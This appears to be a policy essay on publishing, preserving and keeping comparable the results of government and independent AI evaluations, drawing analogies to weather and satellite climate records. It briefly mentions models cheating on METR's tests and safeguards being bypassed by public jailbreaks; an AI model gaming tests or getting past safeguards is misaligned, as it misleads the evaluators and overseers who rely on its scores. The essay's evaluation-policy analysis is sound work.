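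The centre had published little even before the halt. By early May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov, but its news list at NIST shows only four reports on particular models up to then. Two covered joint tests with the UK institute in late 2024, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and the other two covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The counts aren't strictly comparable, since one report can cover several models, but the public clearly never saw most of the work. The centre had not published a report on an American model for eighteen months, and the halt mainly removed the prospect of more.

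Since June the centre has published three assessments, all of Chinese models: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and GLM-5.3 in September. These still contain some information about American models. The GLM-5.2 assessment, released on 17 July, names American models and gives their scores on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and Opus 4.8 38%, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released six days later, gives only averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" in its text. It is unclear whether anyone asked for the change.

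Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt in a letter of 26 June. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre had shown American businesses which Chinese models were unsafe. He accepted that hostile states might steal or sabotage American technology, and asked only that the centre publish "to the extent possible". The officials could say they have nearly met this request, since the work he singled out, on Chinese models, has continued.

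The rules for testing American models are secret as well. The White House says it completed the June order's voluntary framework for pre-release reviews by 1 August. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The organisation argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers may use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. A week after the suit, more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

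The government sent 132 pages of records in September, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", as Marcus (2026) put it in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the government's letter and index, lists three kinds of record:

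- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in total, that name the "trusted partners" allowed to use a model before its release.

The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cited commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. According to The Information, it refused disclosure despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

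### The case for secrecy

Some of the government's reasons for secrecy are strong. Hackers who want a powerful model before its release could use a list of trusted partners to choose which companies to break into. If a report reveals that an unreleased model can attack a certain kind of software, criminals learn where to look while defenders are still repairing it. Classified tests may also draw on unpublished flaws in government networks, or on intelligence about what foreign weapons programmes find difficult, and the test questions alone could reveal either.

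Publishing the exact score that triggers government review could let a developer train or test a model to score just below it. Developers also cooperate voluntarily. They often give the US centre models with reduced safeguards, and they might give it less access if a bad result could appear on a government website. If a company would refuse an evaluation whose results were published, a confidential one that leads it to fix its model may protect the public better.

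Mistakes about publication are also lopsided, because an official can release a wrongly withheld score a month later but can never recall published instructions for an attack. This is a good reason to hold back when in doubt, at least for a while.

These reasons justify withholding attack methods, test questions, partners' names and many facts about unreleased models. They do little to justify withholding a percentage score for a model that anyone can already buy, because a capable attacker can try the model directly. The UK institute has published such scores for years, and the US centre did so in July, apparently without harm, although harm of this kind could be hard to trace. Delaying publication can also cause harm. If nobody warns a hospital about a new model, it may postpone repairs and suffer a break-in that it can't undo.

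No single body can keep the abilities of an open-weight model secret. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, four organisations published tests of it within about six weeks. The US centre published first, on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's results on 29 September. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so results from other organisations were a useful check. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026). Japan's AI safety institute published its assessment on 30 October and found that GLM-5.3 had more than twice the previous model's ability to write attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*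 (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. If officials had stopped the US centre from publishing on GLM-5.3, the public would still have had the other three assessments.

Keeping the framework secret is harder to defend than keeping test results secret. Its thresholds may well need protection, but the procedure, the legal basis and any rights of appeal the companies have would be of little use to a hacker. The government maintains that it cannot release any part of the seven pages separately, even though officials have described the framework in general terms to the press.

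### Data that must be shared and data that should be

Weather agencies settled a similar argument by sorting their data into grades. Every forecast depends on observations from other countries, so national weather services have exchanged them freely for more than a century. In the early 1990s, some European services began selling data and forecasts, and feared that private firms would use the free data to undercut them. American officials wanted everything to stay free.

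The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency to which these services belong, agreed a compromise in 1995. Under its Resolution 40, members *shall* exchange "essential" data free of charge and without restriction. Essential data are the observations needed to forecast the weather and warn of danger. Members *should* also exchange "additional" data, but may put conditions on its commercial use abroad. Researchers and teachers get both kinds free for non-commercial work.

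In 2021 WMO replaced this with a single policy that also covers the oceans, rivers, ice and air quality. Members must share "core" data free and without conditions on use, and should share "recommended" data too. Technical rules specify much of the core data. For example, each country must have surface weather stations no more than about 200 km apart that report every hour, so anyone can count the missing reports.

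Those counts show that a duty to share does not produce data by itself. WMO and its partners have estimated that the least developed countries and small island states supply less than a tenth of the basic observations the rules require of them, while rich countries do much better. The main reason seems to be poverty, since many of the stations needed don't exist or have broken down, and WMO helped set up a fund to pay for them. The problem with the optional data was unwillingness to share. Under the 1995 policy, several European services kept charging for years for additional data they could easily have shared.

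### Grading the products of an AI test

The same two grades would work for AI, with a third for material that evaluators should not publish. WMO had less need for a third grade because barometer readings do not help anyone build a weapon.

| Item | Default | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and settings | Must publish | Details that would reveal secret questions |
| Scores | Must publish by the day of release | A short delay while someone repairs a specific flaw |
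| Transcripts | Should share with other evaluators | Passages that contain dangerous help or trade secrets |
| Dangerous questions | Keep secret | A description, and harmless samples |
| Exploit details | Tell whoever can fix the flaw | Publish after the repair, if the details are then harmless |

**Methods** are the easiest case. They allow others to repeat the work, and governments still publish them even where they are now cautious about results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is the US centre's request, made in November, for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from an AI system. Government bodies from ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the EU, have also agreed a list of good practices, described in NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

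Publishing general guidance does not replace publishing the settings of each test. The GLM-5.2 assessment is a good example. The centre recorded which compressed version of the model it ran, on which chips, and with which safeguards on or off. It also published a special instruction it gave the model for the mathematics tests; without that instruction, the scores were 5–10% lower. Before relying on its own setup, the centre reproduced two of the scores that Z.ai had reported.

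**Scores** should come with the number of attempts, the computing budget and the margin of error. Publishers must also report disappointing and dull results, or readers will see only the ones that suit the publisher. If an evaluator delays a score for security reasons, it should announce the test and say when the delay will end. Someone other than the developer should approve the delay. According to Budd's letter, under the June executive order the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share classified assessments with developers and researchers. That may be sensible for the classified tests, but the public also needs a source whose scores the director doesn't control.

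If a developer is still using a model only internally, the evaluator might delay publishing the score itself. The risk at that stage comes mostly from theft or from the model's behaviour inside the company, and a published score could attract thieves. The evaluator could still share the score with a regulator.

**Transcripts** are the full records of what a model wrote and did during a test. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which a single final score would not have shown. Another evaluator with the transcripts could apply its own rule for cheating, even after METR had lost access to the model. But transcripts contain the questions and often the answers, so publishing them can ruin a private test. Some also reveal the model's raw reasoning, which developers guard closely. An evaluator could reasonably share transcripts with one or two others under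 a confidentiality agreement and publish a few harmless extracts.

The cost of screening transcripts is an obstacle to publishing them. A single attempt at one of the UK institute's simulated attacks can run to 100 million tokens, far too much for anyone to read. A small non-profit might have a duty to share its transcripts but no money to screen them. AI tools could do most of the screening, but one missed passage might be enough to cause harm.

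**Dangerous questions** should stay in sealed custody, but an evaluator can still publish a good deal about them. The US centre describes its private test of cyber safeguards as 30 requests for help with openly malicious tasks, such as building attack tools or evading defences. It tried each model with and without 30 public jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Readers can interpret the score from this description, which gives attackers almost no help.

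**Exploit details** are the steps of a successful attack on ordinary software or a model's safeguards. Software researchers usually report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, so that the maker can't ignore the report. This practice also works for closed models because the developer can repair every copy at once. Anthropic did so with a new classifier after the Amazon report in June.

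Delaying publication until a flaw is fixed doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can repair copies that people have already downloaded. For these models, an evaluator can publish the success rate and withhold the method. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of cases, depending on the test. A company can tell from those results that it should expect attacks. Delay doesn't help with biological and chemical details either, because a recipe for a nerve agent never becomes safe to publish.

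### What shared formats found missing

Even published scores are often hard to use. In July 2026 the US centre scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. The Kimi K3 assessment later that month put the same model at 24% on the same test. It doesn't explain the difference, which could come from chance, new settings or another way of counting. The difference is 2.6 points, about a third of the apparent gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which scored 32%.

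IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores from two runs of nominally the same test can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. After a long investigation into conflicting scores for a LLaMA model, researchers at Hugging Face found that the evaluators had used different testing software.

Every Eval Ever, a project led by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere, tries to prevent this with a common file format. Each record lists who produced the result, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used and what the score means. Contributors may add the model's answer to every question, or leave fields blank. Converters translate results from common testing software, including Inspect. Each record has a permanent identifier, and nobody can delete or quietly overwrite the record. If two results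 conflict, both stay visible.

The database's roughly 230,000 results show how little evaluators usually disclose. Model providers named the service that ran the model only 2% of the time. They gave the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, for fewer than a quarter of their results.

Evaluation Cards, a related project, turns such records into summaries for researchers and policymakers. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, applied them to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 tests. They found that:

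- 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting that a reader would need to repeat the test;
- for the typical test, public sources filled in only 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for;
- only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test;
- where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

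Developers disclosed less about their settings than outsiders did. When both reported, developers filled in none of the fields needed to repeat the test, and outsiders filled in 16.6%.

Some of these figures make reporting look worse than it is. A result counts towards the 96.5% even if it lacks only one setting, and the software that collects the records may miss details that a developer put in a long PDF. The cards also mainly cover public tests, so they are little help in judging how well specialist evaluators document their work on dangerous abilities.

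Nearly all of these scores therefore have a single point of failure, the one party that reported them. Disagreement over the few scores that several parties reported suggests that many of the others would also change if somebody checked them.

A shared format could support the graded rule if evaluators marked each blank field as "unknown" or "withheld", and gave a reason and a review date for anything withheld. At present a blank may mean that the evaluator forgot a setting, never recorded it or chose to hide it. With these labels, a record of a chemistry test could show the score, the settings and the number of questions, and mark the questions as permanently secret. Readers could also count how often each evaluator withholds something, much as WMO counts missing weather reports.

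The Every Eval Ever database is itself vulnerable because it is hosted on Hugging Face. The rule against deletion applies to contributors, but it wouldn't help if Hugging Face lost the files or shut the project down. Like the public tests stored there, the database needs a second copy elsewhere. IBM's researchers estimate that reproducing the results could cost up to $370,000, even without the expensive tests of AI agents and reasoning models.

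## Keeping results comparable when a model, test or evaluator disappears

An evaluator can have access, good tests and open records and still be unable to tell whether models are improving. Suppose an institute scores a model at 70% on a hacking test and then closes. Its successor scores the next model at 50% on a new test. The new model may be weaker, the new test may be harder, or the successor may have allowed less computing power. An evaluator can't tell which from the two scores alone.

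Climate scientists avoid this with a period of overlap, in which they measure the same things with both the old and new instruments. Differences between the readings must then come from the instruments, and scientists can correct for them. The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), an international programme that coordinates climate measurements, includes overlap among its monitoring principles. Governments adopted ten basic principles under the UN climate treaty in 1999 and a fuller set, with rules for satellites, in 2003. Under these principles, operators should assess the effects of a change before making it, document instruments and algorithms as carefully as the data, and keep using old instruments that still work well for as long as possible, "even when these exist on decommissioned satellites".

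### How Landsat linked its satellites

In early June 1999 the newly launched Landsat 7 flew close to Landsat 5 for a few days, and both photographed the same ground 10 to 30 minutes apart. Crops and sunlight barely changed in that time, so most of the difference between paired images came from the instruments. Landsat 8 made a similar pass beneath Landsat 7 in late March 2013. Engineers also check whether an instrument is drifting by comparing images of Saharan sites whose brightness hardly changes from year to year.

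Landsat 7's scan line corrector, which compensated for the satellite's forward motion, failed on 31 May 2003. Every later image had wedge-shaped gaps covering about 22% of the scene, but the remaining pixels were as accurate as before. Landsat 5's main instrument stopped in November 2011, fifteen months before Landsat 8 launched, so the damaged Landsat 7 was the only direct link between them.

The correction depends partly on what is in the image. Landsat 8 records a narrower band of near-infrared light than Landsat 7, so the difference between their readings is not the same over forest as over bare soil. A conversion between two AI tests could likewise work for one family of models and fail for another.

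### Six days' notice

Sea ice and open water give off different amounts of microwave radiation, so satellites can map ice through cloud and in the polar night. The US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) keeps a record of these readings going back to October 1978. From July 1987, the readings came from a series of similar sensors on American military weather satellites, most recently SSMIS. The best-known figure in the record is ice extent, the total area of map cells that are at least 15% covered by ice.

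By 2025 the military satellites were more than a decade past their expected end of life. Congress voted in 2015 to end the programme, according to NOAA's *Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data Distribution Extended Beyond July 31, 2025* (2025). The first satellite of a replacement series was working, but NOAA was not yet receiving its data. NSIDC later explained that gaps in the SSMIS data began in spring 2025, when the Defense Department gave the processing a lower priority.

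| Date in 2025 | What users learned | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | The military would stop processing the data | 30 June |
| 30 June | The Navy had agreed to a postponement | 31 July |
| 30 July | The Navy would continue after all | None given |
| 31 July | The Navy explained how long it would continue | September 2026, or when the sensor fails |

NSIDC therefore had six days to prepare for the loss of its main source. In *SSMIS Data Discontinuation Affecting Sea Ice Index and Sea Ice CDR* (2025), it told users to expect a gap. The Navy's weather centre in Monterey, California, had planned to remove the processing system because it posed a significant cybersecurity risk to the centre's high-performance computers. Late on Friday 27 June, a NASA official asked for another month, according to NOAA's *Suspension of All Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data* (2025).

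The next extension came less than 24 hours before the new deadline. The Navy promised only its best efforts, eight hours a day and five days a week. A spokesperson said officials had found a way to keep providing the data after "feedback from government partners", according to Navy Times' *In reversal, Navy will share satellite data with NOAA until fall 2026* (2025). The security risk may well have been serious, but the agencies could have discussed it with users before setting a cutoff date.

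NSIDC's alternative was AMSR2, a Japanese sensor in orbit since 2012. In June, NSIDC had only a prototype sea-ice product from AMSR2 and had not fully calibrated it against the older data. NSIDC's *SSMIS sunsets AMSR2 rises* (2025) described the change as the first switch to a distinctly different sensor in nearly 40 years. Despite the Navy's reprieve, NSIDC moved its Sea Ice Index, which supplies its public graphs, to AMSR2 on 31 July because the SSMIS data had too many gaps. It also reprocessed all of 2025 so that the year would not mix two sensors, according to NSIDC's *The peak of summer, the depths of winter* (2025).

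The fallback prototype used data from a Japanese sensor, AMSR2, but relied on NASA to process it. NASA then decided to stop the processing, so NSIDC had to drop the prototype after 1 September and look for another provider (NSIDC, 2025).

NOAA assured the public that its weather forecasts would not suffer, because it had many other data sources. Even if that was true, it didn't help the climate record. Forecasters can switch to any sensor that shows today's weather well, but climate scientists need to know how the new sensor's readings compare with the old one's.

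### How large the offset was

*Assessment of sensor change on long-term NSIDC DAAC passive microwave sea ice* (Meier, 2026) compared two sensors, AMSR2 and SSMIS, over 2023–2025. AMSR2 showed less ice, even after NSIDC had reduced its sharper images to roughly the resolution of SSMIS and adjusted its readings to match.

| Region | Season with the largest difference | Largest shortfall in extent | Largest shortfall in per cent |
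|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic | Summer | 100,000–150,000 km² | 3–4% |
| Antarctic | Late spring and early summer | About 200,000 km² | 4–5% |

The difference was small in the Arctic winter. In summer, most of it was near the ice edge, where melting and sensor resolution matter most. A blurry sensor can spread the edge into neighbouring open water, and any cell that reaches 15% ice counts in full.

The shortfall is small compared with the long-term decline in the Arctic's June ice, about 2 million km² since 1979. But June 2025's ice was only 70,000 km² above the record low for that month, so an uncorrected switch of sensors then could have produced a false record low.

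NSIDC removed more of the difference between the two sensors in a second version of the sea-ice record, released in January 2026. The researchers varied the concentration at which an AMSR2 cell counts as ice, using 2023 and 2024 as the overlap, as Windnagel, Meier and Fetterer (2026) describe in *NOAA/NSIDC Climate Data Record of Passive Microwave Sea Ice Concentration Version 6*. The two sensors then agreed to within the uncertainty of the data. The published comparison covers the same two years that the researchers used to derive the correction, so it is a slightly weaker test than a comparison on a third year would have been.

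The new sensor, AMSR2, may have been more accurate than the old one, SSMIS. In a comparison off Greenland on 30 July 2021, SSMIS showed ice where AMSR2 and an ordinary photograph from space showed none. Windnagel and colleagues acknowledge that one day proves little. They adjusted the new readings to the old ones anyway, because for measuring a trend, consistency matters more than accuracy on any one day.

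They had also changed their software, so they ran the new code on the old sensors' data back to 1978. The new code changed average ice extent by about 1,000 km² or less, far too little to be mistaken for the effect of changing sensors. Some of that difference came from an updated programming library that rounded numbers differently and pushed a few cells over a threshold. When AI evaluators upgrade their testing software, they could likewise run stored answers through the new version before changing anything else.

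AMSR2's own replacement went more smoothly. Japan launched AMSR3 in June 2025, and the agencies scheduled an overlap for July and August 2026. NOAA's *Decommissioning of Advanced Microwave Scanning Radiometer (AMSR2) Products and Transition to AMSR3* (2026) gave users reminders two months and 30 days ahead and listed the old and new product names. Even so, NOAA expected some ocean products to be unavailable in September, and products that combine several sensors to lose this input for longer. The two-month overlap is also short for sea ice. If AMSR3's offset varies with the seasons as AMSR2's did, the overlap would miss the Antarctic summer, when the difference was largest.

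### Linking an old test to a new one

AI evaluators can link two tests by giving both to the same models. Suppose three models score 40%, 55% and 70% on an old test and 20%, 30% and 40% on a new one. Each 15-point rise on the old test goes with a 10-point rise on the new one, so the scores lie on a straight line:

new = 0.667 × old − 6.67

A later model takes only the new test and scores 50%. Its estimated score on the old test is (50 + 6.67) / 0.667 = 85%. This suggests that it is well ahead of the model that scored 70%, although its actual score is lower.

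Without the three shared models, the 50% would be of little use for comparing the later model with the earlier 70% model, because there would be no way to tell from it how scores on the two tests correspond. The later model would be worse if the tests were equally hard, but its 50% would be equivalent to 100% on the old test if scores on the new test were always half those on the old.

The straight line equates 100% on the old test with 60% on the new one, so a model that scored 65% on the new test would need a score above 100% on the old one. The estimate of 85% also lies outside the range of the shared models, where small errors grow. If the strongest shared model had scored 43% on the new test instead of 40%, which could easily happen by chance on a 100-question test, the best-fitting line would put the later model at about 80%.

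Item response theory, the method that Ellison and colleagues used to judge biology tests, replaces the line with a curve that stays between 0% and 100%. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If we treat every question in a test as equally hard and set the old test's difficulty to 0, the three shared models' scores give an estimated average difficulty of about 1.09 for the new test.

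| Old test | New test, straight line | New test, curve |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 18% |
| 55% | 30% | 29% |
| 70% | 40% | 44% |
| 85% | 50% | 65% |
| 95% | 57% | 86% |

The line and the curve differ by no more than four points over the range that the shared models cover, but they diverge quickly beyond it. The curve converts the later model's 50% to about 75% on the old test, compared with 85% for the line. Three models are too few to show which is right. An evaluator would need results on both tests from stronger models.

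Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, launched in 2025, applies item response theory to whole benchmarks to place models on one scale, even if they have not all taken the same tests. This works only if enough models have taken more than one test to link the tests, directly or through other tests. The index also reduces each model's ability to one number, so two models with the same score could differ greatly at hacking.

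### Tests that fill up

An overlap has to happen while both tests can still distinguish between models. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath in September 2026, so a later model can score at most two points higher, however much better it is. A perfect score would show only that the model's ability is above some level. The test has become saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the top for it to rank them.

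Older, weaker models may still get mid-range scores on a saturated test, but they can be useless for linking it to a much harder one. Models from before April 2025 all score zero on the UK institute's expert-level hacking tasks, so evaluators can't use them to link those tasks to an easier test. The best time to introduce a harder test is when some models score between perhaps 20% and 80% on both the old test and the new one. At the pace of releases in 2026, that period could last only a few months.

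Correcting a test also makes its old and new scores not directly comparable, even if the test keeps its name. This happened to FrontierMath after its corrections of June 2026. Epoch AI stores the prompt, the model's answer and the score for each question it runs. With records like these, an evaluator can fix some past results without rerunning any models, by excluding problems that were removed from the test or regrading old answers if only the answer key was wrong. If the wording of a question has changed, however, the old models must answer it again.

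### Models that change under the same name

A developer can change a hosted model at any time, and people outside the company may not notice. Comparing Claude Fable 5's hacking scores from before and after the June export order would partly have measured the effect of its new cyber classifier. Some changes are accidental. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse, and the company acknowledged that its own evaluations had missed the problem.

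Repeating a test doesn't always show what changed in a model. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% in March to 2% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither had shown much skill. Narayanan and Kapoor could check this because OpenAI still offered both versions.

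An open-weight model can serve as a fixed reference. The evaluator keeps its own copy and runs the same questions on it and on the hosted model every month. If the reference model's score shifts by more than chance would explain, something in the evaluator's own setup has probably changed. If only the hosted model's score shifts, the change more likely came from the developer. The evaluator should use questions it doesn't need to keep secret, because every run exposes them to the hosted model's developer.

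A change of evaluator needs a similar check. Suppose the old evaluator scored a model at 70% on the old test, and the new evaluator scores it at 66% on the same test and 40% on a new one. About 4 points of the 30-point drop come from differences between the evaluators' setups, or from chance, and the other 26 come from the new test. If the new evaluator had skipped the old test, the whole drop would have looked like a difference between the tests.

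### Retired models

Developers eventually withdraw models, and after that nobody outside the company can run an old model on a new test. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date the company might retire each model. The dates for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are 9 June 2027 and 1 September 2027, each exactly one year after launch. Models can be marked for withdrawal much sooner, as when Anthropic deprecated Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026, about two months after the UK institute published its evaluation of the model.

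Retiring a model also prevents evaluators from replicating its test results. While GPT-5.6 Sol is available, another evaluator can rerun METR's tasks under conditions that make cheating harder. After the model is retired, that evaluator could only regrade METR's transcripts. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists "limitations on research" among the downsides of retiring models.

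Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released to the public, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen from other developers, but that practical access to old models remained unsolved.

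The promise makes a later comparison possible, but doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will let an outside evaluator run one. The company hopes to make past models public again "at some point". For now, the public normally loses access to a retired model while Anthropic keeps the weights, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, as an exception, keeps it available to paying customers.

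To reproduce an old result, an evaluator would need not only the weights but also the classifiers, hidden instructions and settings used with them, and software that still runs the model. Anthropic's promise about released models may not cover versions without safeguards. The promise also lasts only as long as the company does, which makes Anthropic a single point of failure for preserving its own models.

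Limited access would help a lot, as it did with AMSR-E, one of AMSR2's predecessors. A problem with its rotating antenna stopped AMSR-E in October 2011, seven months before AMSR2 was launched. Engineers later judged it safe to restart the antenna at 2 turns a minute instead of the usual 40. The sensor then produced only a fraction of its normal data, but researchers could still compare those data with AMSR2's where both sensors had observed the same places, as described in *Intercalibration of AMSR2 sea ice concentration estimates using limited AMSR-E information*.

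A developer could do the same with a retired model by running it slowly on a few spare machines for a week, for named evaluators only. This would cost little for a test made up of questions, but more for the UK institute's longest simulated attack, because ten attempts can use a billion tokens per model. Evaluators should do the linking for tests like that before the developer retires the model.

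### A handover checklist

An evaluator that is closing, or replacing a test, should work through these steps while it still has staff and access.

1. Announce the last day of testing, name a contact, and choose a date that leaves time for the overlap. (Legal duties can make such notice compulsory.)
2. Record the exact version of each model, the dates of testing, the safeguards and the computing budget. Reuel and colleagues found that "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" could all refer to the same model in different sources.
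3. Record which part of a test each score covers. A score labelled "MATH" may come from only the advanced questions in a 500-question subset.
4. Give the successor every prompt, answer and score, the grading rules and the exact version of the code, with secret questions in sealed custody.
5. Choose at least five models for the overlap, from weak to strong and from more than one developer. Include two open-weight models that the successor can keep.
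6. Ask developers to keep the closed models in that group available until the overlap is over, with the same safeguards and settings.
7. Have the successor repeat the old test on some of these models before it changes anything. Investigate any difference larger than chance would explain.
8. Run the new test on the same models. Leave one model out when fitting the conversion, then see how well the conversion predicts that model's score.
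9. Publish the conversion with its margin of error and the range of scores it covers. Keep the original scores beside the converted ones.
10. Keep the old test running until the successor has published results on at least one major new model.

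## Writing duties that survive a change of budget or government

An evaluator needs both warning and money to hand over its work properly. A continuity obligation can secure both. It is a legal or contractual duty to keep a service, record or access going, or to hand it over in an orderly way. The US centre has never had one. Between June 2025 and November 2026 it got two new names, three heads and an informal line of command to the White House, and it stopped publishing reports on American models. Apparently, these changes could all be made legally.

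### The US centre's legal basis

The Commerce Department set up the centre in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Biden had signed an executive order on AI a few days earlier. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, but the centre continued because the department could run it under the general powers of its parent, NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre and gave it a more industry-friendly purpose but kept it inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers. Congress did not vote on the founding or the change, and the department could probably close the centre without a vote too.

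Congress gave the centre "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That wording sets no minimum. The centre had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, although the models it tested had become far more capable. The Associated Press, in its story on ABC News, puts this at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. The think tank IFP estimates that the US centre would need at least $84 million a year for the AI-readiness tasks in the administration's own AI plan. (IFP gives the current operating budget as $15 million, perhaps because it counts money from other sources.) The UK institute has more money, but it was not established by statute either. It is part of a government department, and ministers could shrink it in their next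 budget.

The centre's leadership has been just as unsettled. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, but Khanna (2026), a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to Lutnick, cites press reports that the White House had forced out both men. NIST's own director, Arvind Raman, has run the centre since. The Commerce Department said in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it still had not done so in November.

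By then officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money, which is possible, given how little it gets now.

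Khanna also complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI plan, the centre was to publish such findings "as appropriate", and that wording allowed officials to stop without disobeying the plan.

### The House bill

A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June with four co-sponsors (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The House science committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0. The main text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would have changed little about the centre's recent troubles.

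| What happened | What the bill would change |
|---|---|
| The Commerce Secretary chose a new name and purpose | Congress would set both |
| Funding stayed at $10 million | The bill authorises $20 million a year, but a separate vote would have to provide it |
| Two directors left within months | Nothing, because the director would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal |
| Officials stopped reports on American models | Nothing, because the director "may" publish assessments |
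| Staff began reporting to the White House | Little, though the director could send findings straight to the National Security Council |

The bill would also require the centre to get a developer's consent before publishing information the developer supplied. It would lapse five years after becoming law. The bill's best protection against an unexpected closure of the centre is a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget, goals and staffing, which would at least give lawmakers a regular chance to notice problems.

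Committee members added work without adding money. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* lists amendments on standards for AI agents, on research into explaining how models work, and on trends in AI that does AI research. Obernolte proposed raising the authorised funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. Members of both parties support more funding. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

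Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Supporters of H.R. 9363 will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### What the executive order moved

While the bill was pending, the president gave part of the testing to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of the classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not mention the US centre, and it mentions NIST only as the body through which the Commerce Secretary gives advice.

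The order covers only cyber abilities, so it does not change the centre's work on chemical and biological dangers. The country now has two groups of government testers for cyberattacks instead of one. The second group adds skill and secure computing, but it improves reliability less, because both groups answer to the president and both need developers to volunteer their models.

The next president could also revoke the order in a day, and Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. The current order applies "subject to the availability of appropriations" and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that it relies on existing money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for one of the order's main tasks, a clearinghouse for software flaws.

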